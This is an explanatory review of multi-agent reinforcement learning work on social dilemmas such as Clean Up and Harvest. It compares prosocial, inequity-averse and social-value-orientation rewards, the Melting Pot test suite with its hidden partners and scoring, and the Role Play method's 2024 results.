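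In an example Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 2 each, a forager always earns 1 and a lone hunter earns −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it expects the other to hunt with a probability of at least 0.75. For a prosocial player with q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, because it also counts the loss its partner would take by hunting alone. The prosocial player therefore hunts more readily, and its partner learns to hunt too. In two-player games, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In some five-player versions, even many prosocial agents made little difference.

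Peysakhovich and Lerer advise against values of q near 1, because an agent with such a value can learn to give up more reward than its partner gains. An agent with q at or below 0.5 gives up its own reward only when their combined reward rises.

However, shared reward is known to cause the lazy agent problem. Every agent receives the same utility no matter who did the work, so an agent that does nothing while its teammates earn gets little training signal to change. Shared reward also makes it harder for an agent to learn which apples its own actions affected as the group grows. When five agents earn equally, four of every five apples in an agent's utility come from the others.

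*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) compared training rewards in a two-player version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Each method had ten runs, and an agent counted as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. An equality of 0 means one player got everything, and 1 means equal shares.

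| Training reward | Runs with two cleaners | Runs with one cleaner | Joint reward per step | Equality | Cleaning actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Shared | 0 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

Every run ended with one cleaner and one free-rider under both shared reward and selfish training, so the lazy agent problem isn't needed to explain the split. With only two players, a selfish agent has to clean if the other won't, or no apples grow. Under shared reward, the cleaner worked harder than under selfish training, and the pair earned half as much again, but nearly all of it went to the free-rider.

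The last row belongs to a utility that Wei and colleagues designed themselves. It applies to returns instead of single rewards:

u = (0.3 · R_own^0.2 + 0.7 · R_other^0.2)^5.

The utility u rises with either player's return, but much more when both earn something. If the two agents earn 5 each, u is 5. If the other player gets all 10, u falls to 1.7, and if the agent keeps all 10, u is 0.02. A summed reward would treat the three outcomes as equal. With this utility, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs.

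Wei and colleagues compared the methods in two-player Harvest on a single random seed. The inequity-averse pair earned the least, 0.43 per step against 0.49 for the selfish pair. In groups of five, by contrast, envy brought large gains.

### One angle, two different rewards

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, replaces the labels with an angle on a plot that has a player's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. An angle of 0° means the player cares only about its own reward, 90° only about the others', and 45° about both equally. Below 0°, the player wants the others to earn less. Psychologists call people prosocial between about 22° and 57°, altruistic above that range and competitive below −12°, according to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025).

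Researchers have turned the angle into a training reward in two ways. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a weighted sum. With r̄ for the average reward of the other players,

uᵢ = rᵢ · cos θ + r̄ · sin θ.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treated the angle as a target. They measured the actual angle, atan(r̄/rᵢ), from smoothed rewards and penalised the agent for missing its target:

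uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |target angle − actual angle|.

At 45°, the two versions produce very different partners. When only the other player eats, the weighted sum gives the partner a utility of +0.71. The target version gives it a penalty because the actual angle is 90°, and the penalty is just as large when only the partner eats. A 45° partner built with the target version is therefore another inequity-averse partner, with equal weights on being ahead and behind. McKee and colleagues also compare it to inequity aversion.

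The weighted sum at 45° also differs from a summed reward when there are more than two players. In a five-player game, it gives the partner's own reward the same weight as the average reward of the other four. Giving up one apple is therefore worthwhile only if the others gain more than four in total, whereas under a summed reward they need to gain only more than one. An angle of about 76° would weight all five players equally.

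McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. They called the 0° agents individualistic, the 45° agents prosocial and the 90° agents altruistic.

| Population | Clean Up: collective return | Clean Up: equality | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
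| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

The prosocial populations earned almost nothing in Clean Up. Anyone who had frozen one of these agents as a "prosocial partner" to clean the river would have tested learners with a partner about as useless as a selfish one. The target formula is probably part of the reason, because a group in which nobody eats has hardly any inequality to correct. The choice of w may also have contributed, because McKee and colleagues picked the value that gave altruistic populations the highest return and used it for all the others, without tuning it separately for the 45° agents.

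The altruistic populations did much better, but a few of their agents collected most of the reward. Each agent was trained to favour the others' reward over its own, so some agents had to be the recipients. Most did the work while a few mainly ate what it produced, which McKee and colleagues see as a variant of the lazy agent problem. A tester who picks two agents from one population, with the same training reward and label, can therefore get one that only cleans and one that only eats. The mixed populations largely avoided this split in Clean Up and earned more than three times as much there.

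### Who the partner trained with

An agent's behavior also depends on the partners it trains with. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to negotiate a contract with six optional clauses. Each clause had a positive or negative point value for each side, and the agents took turns proposing which clauses to include. If they had not agreed after 30 offers, both got −0.5.

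A selfish agent's training reward was its own points. A "prosocial" agent also got its own points, but only if both sides scored above zero and no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. Otherwise it got −0.5. This reward does not add the two sides' points together, so "prosocial" has yet another meaning here.

Two agents with the same selfish reward behaved differently depending on the opponent they had trained against. When they met, the one trained against a selfish opponent scored 0.48 and the one trained against a prosocial opponent scored 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They reached agreement only 59% of the time. The effect was larger among prosocial agents, where the one trained against a selfish opponent had apparently learned to give less away and won by 0.68 to 0.51.

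The selfish agent trained against another selfish agent led the one trained against a prosocial opponent by 0.06, but the way it was selected could alone account for that lead. When two selfish agents trained together, one scored 0.69 and the other 0.54, and Sunder and colleagues entered only the stronger one in the later matches. Against human players the order was reversed. The agent trained against a prosocial opponent won by 0.61 to 0.39, and the one trained against a selfish opponent won by 0.58 to 0.44.

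A wide range of training rewards does not guarantee a wide range of behaviour either. Madhushani and colleagues trained partners at angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° for versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, then froze them. The partners with larger angles cooperated more, whereas four partners trained on plain selfish reward behaved much alike. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the four partners trained at different angles either cooperated or defected regardless of what the other player did. Defecting is the best reply to all of them, and a learner trained with them learned to defect against everybody.

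In the three-rule tournament example, always-defect also stayed ahead of tit-for-tat unless enough partners reciprocated. A test with one selfish and one prosocial partner may well include no reciprocating partner. An envious partner with a fining beam retaliates against whoever is ahead, who may not be the player who defected.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how inequity aversion works out when players earn different amounts for the same behaviour. In its ten-player Harvest, half the agents got 0.5 for an apple and half got 1.5. With α = 5 and a single other player, if a low earner and a high earner each eat one apple, the low earner's utility is 0.5 − 5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −4.5, although neither has done anything wrong. In the experiment, the inequity-averse low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Low earners trained with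 a target angle singled out the high earners and hit them with a beam that removed a player for 25 steps.

The remedy that Demir and colleagues propose is to measure each player's running total against that player's own lowest and highest totals so far in the episode:

(e − lowest e)/(highest e − lowest e).

They also let the strength of the penalties differ between agents. With these changes, the low earners in Harvest went back to harvesting and no longer singled out the high earners. However, a player whom others have kept poor for the whole episode has a low maximum, so even a small reward counts as doing well under the new measure.

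A frozen inequity-averse partner still needs the inputs it was trained with. Hughes and colleagues let their agents see every player's running reward total at every step, so the test must supply those totals too. Demir and colleagues instead use estimates that agents share when they are in view of one another, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) doesn't use the others' rewards at all.

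## Melting Pot: test partners hidden during training

Researchers trained the partners described so far on a chosen reward and then observed how they behaved. Some "prosocial" partners hardly cleaned the river. For Melting Pot, a test suite built at DeepMind in 2021, Leibo and colleagues first decided what a partner should do, such as eat apples and never clean, and then looked for a reward or script that produced this behaviour. They also kept the finished partners out of the learners' training, as image recognition researchers do with test images. Guo and colleagues describe the suite as the first standardized benchmark for learners in sequential social dilemmas.

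### From training to a score

Melting Pot calls a game with its map, objects and rules a substrate. It calls the frozen partners the background population and the agents under test the focal population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and is used only for testing.

1. The training method gets unlimited access to the substrate but never meets the partners. In the 2021 experiment, each method trained one agent per seat, all playing together. Training may use extra information, such as the other players' observations, but the agents have to do without it in the test.
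2. The scenario assigns some seats to learners and the rest to partners. Let cᵢ be 1 if seat i belongs to a learner and 0 if it belongs to a partner.
3. For each seat, the tester draws an agent at random, from the focal population if cᵢ = 1 and from the background population if cᵢ = 0.
4. The agents play without further training, and the tester averages the returns of the learners' seats.

With N seats, m of them for learners, the score is

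focal per-capita return = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N seats and E averages over the random draws and over chance events in the game. The partners' returns drop out because their cᵢ is 0.

The draws in step 3 are independent, so one agent can fill two seats while another is missing, which matters for groups that divide the work. If a method trains seven agents for Clean Up and one of them does all the cleaning, a scenario with four seats for learners will leave out the cleaner with a probability of (6/7)⁴, or 54%. Leibo and colleagues penalise such specialists on purpose because they want agents that can sort out who does what during the episode.

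### Residents, visitors and copies

In resident mode, learners outnumber partners. One Clean Up scenario puts four learners with three partners that eat apples and never clean, to test whether the four can keep apples growing for everybody. In visitor mode, partners outnumber learners. In a version of Bach or Stravinsky, the learner joins a group that always plays Bach. It should play Bach too, even when its role earns 3 for agreeing on Stravinsky and only 2 for agreeing on Bach. Some scenarios have equal numbers of learners and partners.

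In universalization mode, the tester draws a single agent and puts copies of it in every seat to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two food-producing cycles of reactions running. Agents trained with OPRE, one of the methods in the 2021 experiment, averaged 237.9 in training and between 139 and 178 with unfamiliar partners. They averaged 1.5 with copies of themselves, because individual agents had learned one part of the work and relied on others for the rest.

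Clean Up had seven scenarios with partners in 2021.

| Scenario | Learners | Partners | What the partners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Clean, and rarely eat |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Eat, and never clean |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, cleaning first |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | The same, eating first |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans while at least one other player cleans |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean while at least two other players clean |
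| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans while at least two other players clean |

Small differences between partners can change what a learner should do. In scenario 5, two learners have to start cleaning before the two partners join in. One learner can then go back to the orchard, because each partner still sees two others cleaning, the remaining learner and the other partner. In scenario 6, two learners and the partner make three cleaners, one more than the most efficient number. But if a learner leaves, the partner sees only one other cleaner and leaves too. A single cleaner can't keep up with the pollution, so the learners do best if they both keep cleaning.

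### Making a partner to order

Leibo and colleagues call the partners bots and make them in three steps.

The first is specification, in which a designer can reward a bot for any event the substrate reports, such as a player eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam. This makes the bot's task much easier than that of a learner, which gets only an image of its surroundings and the game's own reward. To make a defector for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer rewards the bot for picking up the objects that stand for defection.

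This works even for behaviour that nobody knows how to train directly. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two players have to guard a room together and trust each other not to strip it. Learning methods rarely produced this cooperation, so the designers instead penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, guard its own entrance and harvest its half without stripping it. Such a bot is a reliable partner for a learner in the other half, although it never learned to trust its partner.

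When a behaviour was too complicated for a single reward, the designers trained a "puppet", a network that takes a goal as an extra input. During training, the goal switches at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current one. During the test, a short Python script sets the goals. The Clean Up bot that cleans only if others do is a puppet, and the script sets its goal to cleaning or eating depending on how many other players are cleaning.

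The second step is to train the bots. Because they have to cope with learners they have never met, the designers trained them alongside other agents that were likely to resemble those learners. In the third step, quality control, they tested the bots in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and rejected any that did not behave as intended. This check is sensible but small, and it cannot show how a bot will behave with every learner it later meets.

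Specifying partners by their behaviour leaves some types out. The Clean Up bots include close equivalents of selfish and altruistic partners, as well as several reciprocators. But none of them reacts to how much the other players earn, so the scenarios include nothing like an inequity-averse partner.

### The 2021 experiment

The first version of the suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three methods for a billion steps on each substrate. A3C was a well-established general method, and V-MPO was a newer one with strong results in single-agent tasks. OPRE, which was designed for several agents, chooses among 16 sub-policies and also uses the other players' observations during training. Each method had a prosocial variant that trained on the average reward of all players. For comparison, the experiment included random play and "exploiters",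 agents that trained directly on a test scenario.

V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and A3C, but it owed its lead to competitive games. In mixed-motive games the three did about equally well. Switching a method to shared reward made a far bigger difference there, and the partners determined whether it helped or hurt. (Each method had one training run per substrate, so small gaps in the tables below may be luck.)

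These are the focal returns in Clean Up:

| Partners | A3C | A3C prosocial | OPRE | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO | V-MPO prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training group) | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four that clean | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Three that never clean | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| One that cleans if another does | 35.7 | 144.9 | 76.8 | 124.9 | 65.8 | 250.5 |
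| None (copies of one agent) | 0.0 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 13.5 |

Leibo and colleagues concluded that only the prosocial variants had learned anything clearly better than random play. As the training row shows, agents trained on their own reward never learned to clean, so no apples grew and they had no reward to learn from. The prosocial variants share reward, so a cleaner gets a seventh of the reward for every apple that anyone eats.

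Yet with four partners that do the cleaning, ordinary OPRE beat its prosocial variant by 330.6 to 290.7. A tester who had used only those partners would have preferred the ordinary version, which earns nothing when its partners don't clean. The last row shows that prosocial V-MPO has a weakness too, since its score fell from 188.6 in its training group to 13.5 with copies of a single agent. This suggests that its agents had split into cleaners and eaters.

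In Commons Harvest: Open, the suite's sixteen-player version of Harvest, which learner scored highest depended on the number of greedy partners. These partners harvest without restraint and often use a beam that removes other players.

| Greedy partners | A3C | A3C prosocial | OPRE | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO | V-MPO prosocial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training group) | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
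| Two of sixteen | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Six of sixteen | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

The ordinary agents scored about 16 whoever their partners were, presumably because they stripped the orchard themselves. Even random play scored nearly twice as much in training. The prosocial agents left apples to grow back, which raised their scores when they played with each other. They lost most of that advantage with two greedy partners, and with six, the prosocial variant of every method scored lower than the ordinary one. The Schelling diagram for Harvest predicts this pattern, since restraint lowers a player's reward when its partners defect.

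### Stag Hunt and the cost of a tie

The prosocial variants of A3C and OPRE lost more than an advantage in Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky. These are the figures behind their fall towards random play:

| Game and partners | A3C | A3C prosocial | OPRE | OPRE prosocial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training group | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
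| Stag Hunt, seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training group | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, all Bach | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

In all these games, eight players walk around collecting objects that stand for the options of a matrix game, then hit each other with a beam to settle a round. The mix of objects a player has collected sets its strategy, so three "stag" objects and one "hare" object mean stag with a weight of 0.75. After a round, the player that earned less leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps. If both earned the same, the player that was hit leaves.

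Leibo and colleagues' explanation, that defectors exploited agents that had practised only cooperation, fits the hare hunters well. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns 0 and has to sit out for 200 steps, while the hare hunter earns 2.

But the explanation can't be complete, because the prosocial agents also fell behind when all seven partners cooperated by hunting stag, and Bach or Stravinsky has no defectors. The rule about ties may account for part of this. Two stag hunters earn 4 each, and then the player hit by the beam leaves, so an agent trained on its own reward has good reason to fire first. Under shared reward, an agent doesn't care which player stays in the game, so a prosocial agent may never learn to protect its place. Its training partners are equally indifferent, so the weakness would show up only with unfamiliar partners.

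### Does the score reward exploitation?

The version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with these rules makes a strong case against focal return as a measure of good social behaviour.

| Partners | A3C | A3C prosocial | V-MPO | V-MPO prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training group) | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Seven unconditional cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Seven that defect for good after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 | 33.3 | 10.1 |
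| Two unconditional cooperators, six learners | 10.7 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| None (copies of one agent) | 7.1 | 19.1 | 7.2 | 18.3 |

Ordinary A3C scored more than five times as high as its prosocial variant when playing with seven unconditional cooperators. According to the notes to this scenario, a rational visitor should exploit these partners. Payoffs alone would give a defector only a third more than a cooperator (4 against 3). The rest of the gap probably comes from the removal rule, because a defector wins every round against a cooperator and stays to meet the next one. The ordinary variants, which had apparently learned to defect in training, earned even more with the partners in the third row, although the designers had expected those partners to reward cooperation until shortly before the end.

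The modes partly guard against rewarding defection. When six of the eight players are learners, or all eight are copies of one agent, defecting also hurts other learners, and the prosocial variants score highest. Focal return counts this harm but ignores the harm learners do to partners. How much that omission affects the final ranking depends on how many visitor scenarios the suite contains.

Leibo and colleagues also measure how the partners fare, using partner return and the equality of the partners' returns as secondary measures. On average, partners earned more when they played with the prosocial variant of each method. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial variants had fallen into the lazy agent problem and helped others little. The partners' returns rarely became less equal. In Chicken, partners earned far more with prosocial learners, but their returns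 were slightly less equal, probably because not every partner found a prosocial learner to exploit.

These averages leave out resident scenarios, which have few partners to average over. For Clean Up, that excludes the scenario where three free riders rely on the learners' cleaning. More importantly, a secondary measure doesn't change who wins, so a developer who wants a high rank still gains by exploiting the partners. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading entry in the 2023 contest may have targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

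In *Melting Pot 2.0*, the report on the suite's second version, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) argue against ranking learners by everybody's total reward because that total is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it cannot serve for the whole suite. That is true, but it only rules out total reward as a single measure for all games and doesn't show that focal return is the better measure in Clean Up. They also concede that focal return is insensitive to how the learners share the reward among themselves. For example, if agents learned to take turns in an orchard that one of them could have kept for itself, their score would not improve.

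A later contest changed the scenarios instead of the score. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) carried the substrates, background populations, and resident and visitor modes over to agents built on language models. They aimed to include only scenarios where an agent does well if and only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. This criterion excludes scenarios where any agent can exploit its partners without consequence. It also requires the designers to decide in advance which strategies count as cooperative.

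### Exploiters as a yardstick

Raw returns differ widely between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them before averaging:

score = (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R),

where the lowest and highest values come from all the agents tried on that scenario. Random play was meant to mark the bottom and an exploiter the top. An exploiter is an A3C agent that trains for up to a billion steps on one test scenario, with the hidden partners present, to maximise its own return. It ought to show what an agent could earn if it knew its partners in advance.

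This works when a single learner joins a group of simple partners. With seven unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploiter earned 55.7, compared with 30.9 for the best ordinary method. When a scenario has several learners, each is a separate selfish exploiter, so they face the same dilemma as any other selfish group. With free riders in Clean Up, the exploiters earned 0.0, while prosocial V-MPO earned 28.4. With two greedy partners in Commons Harvest: Open, they earned 16.1, compared with 24.5 for prosocial V-MPO. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their reward might give a better bound.

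Exploiters can also fail because the partners are too strong. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight over an area, the exploiters lost one scenario by 991 points, while ordinary V-MPO won it by 628. V-MPO had trained against opponents that improved along with it, but the exploiters faced fully trained players from the first step and never won often enough to learn how. An exploiter's return is therefore only what one method reached in a limited time, and the best response may earn much more.

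If the top of the scale is too low, every learner looks better than it should. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios where the exploiter did no better than random play, including the one with free riders in Clean Up, and warn that the rescaled scores there are artificially high. A very low bottom can also inflate scores. In Coins, the game that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, random play has a return far below zero, presumably because a random player picks up few coins while the other player takes many of its colour. If random play earned −100 and the best agent earned 5, an agent that earned 0 would score 0.95. All the methods scored well in Coins, although none had learned to cooperate.

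In one set of cooking scenarios, a random agent scored higher than the trained agents. The skilled partners earned the shared reward on their own, and the random agent got in their way less than the trained ones did. A high focal return is therefore evidence of skill only if it exceeds what a random agent earns with the same partners.

### Melting Pot 2.0 and later use

The second version has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Players can now have different roles, with different observations and actions, and a training method has to supply agents for each role. Agapiou and colleagues also trained each method three times per substrate instead of once.

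Many partners also changed. In Clean Up, the simplest reciprocator now waits for two other players to clean before it joins in, instead of one. A new "nice" reciprocator starts by cleaning and continues for at least 200 steps whatever the learners do. In Coins, some partners forgive up to two stolen coins and others retaliate after one. The harshest spend a phase seeking out the learner's coins to hurt it, even though this lowers their own reward. In Harvest, some greedy partners never use the beam, so a tester can separate the effect of greed from that of aggression.

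The universalization test seems to have been dropped. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which announced the first version, listed three aims for an agent, including passing this test. The software's current PyPI page, *dm meltingpot*, lists only the other two, and the new scenarios for Clean Up include no such test. This removes one of the checks that penalized agents for exploiting others.

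In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, went from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that rescales the agent's estimates of future reward, which only V-MPO had in 2021 and all three had in 2022. Prosocial variants again did worse overall, but they did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where they had done badly in 2021. Because the partners, games and learners had all changed, it is impossible to tell from these results which change was responsible, but the 2021 ranking in those games clearly does not hold for shared reward in general.

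Smaller revisions can also affect a comparison. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, the developers added the contest's scenarios in June 2024 but used the wrong bot in one Clean Up scenario, which they corrected in a later release. Scores from that scenario are comparable only if they come from the same version.

Researchers still use the suite in 2026, though often without testing agents with partners hidden during training. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) kept the partners hidden in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their agent estimates where an out-of-sight partner is and what that partner will do next. In a two-player version of Coop Mining, it earned 213.5 with three of the suite's bots that it had never met, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two earlier methods. This test is much narrower than the full suite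 because it used only three partners in one modified game.

Other papers use Melting Pot's games without its test partners. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) uses Commons Harvest: Open as a training environment for a new learning method. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single policy to act out ten personas in Harvest, Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and measures how often an agent's behaviour reveals which persona it was given. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also replaces the reward. In its version of Commons Harvest: Partnership, a player earns 1 point for its first apple and loses that point if another player hits it with the beam. Later apples earn nothing, so the players have little reason to strip the orchard, and most of the original dilemma disappears.

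## The 2024 test with all three partners in Harvest and Clean Up

Melting Pot has no inequity-averse partner for Clean Up. In November 2024, Long and colleagues used Melting Pot's software but trained their own partners, one selfish, one prosocial and one inequity-averse. They tested seven learners with each partner in two-player versions of Harvest and Clean Up. Four of the learners came from existing methods, and the other three were versions of Role Play, the method the paper introduced.

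### One network with eight roles

Agents that must interact with unfamiliar agents are usually trained with a pool of varied policies. Long and colleagues argue that such a pool covers only a narrow range of behaviour, a limitation that matters more when the players' interests conflict. Their method, Role Play, instead trains one network that can take on eight roles, each defined by an angle of social value orientation, with the angles spaced 45° apart.

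Training repeats four steps:

1. Each player receives a random role.
2. At every time step, a small second network, the role predictor, guesses the partner's role from what the agent has observed so far. The policy then picks an action based on its current observation, its own role and this guess.
3. A formula turns the game's rewards into the utility for the player's role.
4. The training algorithm corrects the predictor towards the partner's true role and updates the policy. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to adjust to a partner while they play.

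With r for the agent's own reward and r̄ for the partner's, the utility at angle z is

u = 0.3 · r + 0.7 · (r · cos z + r̄ · sin z).

For five of the eight roles, this gives the following weights:

| Role | Weight on own reward | Weight on partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (90°) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Individualistic (0°) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Competitive (−45°) | 0.79 | −0.49 |
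| Sadistic (−90°) | 0.30 | −0.70 |

The names of the roles are only approximate. The altruistic agent still cares somewhat about its own apples, and the prosocial agent will give up an apple only if its partner gains more than 1.6. An angle of about 63° would weight both players' apples equally, as a summed reward does. (In one printing of the formula, Long and colleagues put absolute-value bars around the part in brackets. Taken literally, these would give the sadistic role the same utility as the altruistic one. The roles behave too differently for that, so the bars are probably a misprint.)

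The predictor usually picks the right role or a similar one, though it does slightly worse in Clean Up. Long and colleagues expect predicting roles to get harder with more players. With four partners instead of one, there would be 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of roles to tell apart.

They also prove a bound on how much the agent's return can change with an unfamiliar partner. If the partner's probability of taking each action is always within a fraction ε of what one of the eight roles would give it, the agent's return with the partner differs from its return with that role by a fraction of at most about εT, where T is the number of steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, guaranteeing a difference below 10% requires an ε of about 0.0001. Hardly any separately trained partner will match a role so closely, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

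### The baselines, the partners and the score

The four baselines are existing methods that first train a pool of 16 policies and then train a final policy to play well with the pool. They differ in how they make the pool varied.

| Baseline | Source of variety |
|---|---|
| TrajeDi | Pushes the policies' action probabilities apart during training |
| AnyPlay | Adds a training loss and extra rewards that help agents play with partners from other runs and methods |
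| BRDiv | Judges how different two policies are by the returns they earn with each other's teammates |
| HSP | Rewards policies for particular events in the game, as if each had its own hidden preferences |

All four baselines were designed with cooperative games in mind, so Long and colleagues trained them on collective reward and scored every learner by collective return, "to ensure fairness". This is reasonable up to a point, since it would be odd to train a method to raise collective return and then penalize it for earning too little itself. But the test therefore doesn't measure focal return.

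The partners were trained through ordinary self-play, with one policy for each type of reward. The inequity-averse partner had the usual weights of 5 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead. None of the learners trained with any of the three partners.

### Harvest: the inequity-averse partner makes the difference

These are the average collective returns in Harvest, with spreads in brackets:

| Learner | Selfish partner | Prosocial partner | Inequity-averse partner |
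|---|---|---|---|
| AnyPlay | 20.62 (4.91) | 25.13 (5.29) | 3.19 (9.12) |
| TrajeDi | 19.74 (5.21) | 23.95 (5.96) | 3.07 (11.06) |
| BRDiv | 12.45 (8.73) | 16.46 (5.57) | −26.97 (17.13) |
| HSP | 21.71 (8.01) | 23.24 (14.23) | 4.95 (10.95) |
| Role Play, 0° | 6.94 (12.71) | 13.28 (14.06) | 6.35 (5.82) |
| Role Play, 45° | 20.46 (3.92) | 23.57 (5.56) | 15.15 (4.35) |
| Role Play, 90° | 20.60 (3.52) | 25.84 (3.98) | 15.61 (6.94) |

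HSP ranks first with the selfish partner but fifth with the prosocial one, because its score rises less than every other learner's. The individualistic version of Role Play ranks last with both of these partners and third with the inequity-averse one. It moves up because its score barely changes between the selfish and the inequity-averse partner, while each baseline's score drops by more than 16 points.

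Some of these changes in rank are probably noise. Long and colleagues do not define the figures in brackets, but they are probably standard deviations across episodes, as in the paper's tests with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Those tests used 100 episodes per pairing. If the Harvest tests did too, HSP's lead over AnyPlay with the selfish partner is 1.09, with a standard error of

√(8.01²/100 + 4.91²/100) = 0.94.

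With the prosocial partner, HSP trails AnyPlay by 1.89, with a standard error of 1.52. Neither gap is reliable, so HSP's fall from first to fifth place may mean little. With the inequity-averse partner, the altruistic version of Role Play leads HSP by 10.66, with a standard error of only 1.30. (These errors cover only chance differences between episodes. A second training run of the same method could produce a rather different policy.)

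The averages show how much depends on that one partner.

| Learner | Average over selfish and prosocial partners | Average over all three |
|---|---|---|
| Role Play, 90° | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| AnyPlay | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| HSP | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| Role Play, 45° | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| TrajeDi | 21.8 | 15.6 |
| BRDiv | 14.5 | 0.6 |
| Role Play, 0° | 10.1 | 8.9 |

With only the selfish and prosocial partners, the top five learners score within 1.4 points of each other, which a tester would probably have called a tie. Adding the inequity-averse partner puts two versions of Role Play clearly ahead.

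Long and colleagues explain that Role Play had learned to dodge aggressive partners and keep harvesting. BRDiv had learned to compete for apples, and it stripped the orchard when playing with the selfish partner. An envious partner with a beam has good reason to fire at such a player. Apples can only add to the total, so a total below zero means that the beam deducts points as well as removing its target for a few steps. Since the paper doesn't give the size of the deduction, a gap of ten points between two learners could mean ten apples or just a few shots.

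The partner may also have been more hostile than its name suggests. The formula that Long and colleagues print compares the two players' rewards within a single step and omits the smoothed running totals that Hughes and colleagues introduced. The code may include them, since the paper cites Hughes and colleagues for this reward. If the code follows the printed formula, however, nearly every apple the partner eats adds 0.95 to its utility and nearly every apple the learner eats subtracts 5, because the two players seldom eat in the same step. This holds even when the learner is far behind, so the partner can't reduce its envy by catching up.

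For apples, these weights correspond to a social value orientation of −79°. Role Play's sadistic role, with weights of 0.30 and −0.70, is at −67°. The "inequity-averse" partner would therefore closely resemble a type of player that Role Play had trained with throughout. The baselines had trained for joint reward, probably with few such players, if any. The selfish partner was not really new to Role Play either, because it was trained on exactly the reward of the 0° role. Role Play had not trained with any of the three partners' policies, but it had trained with players that had similar goals.

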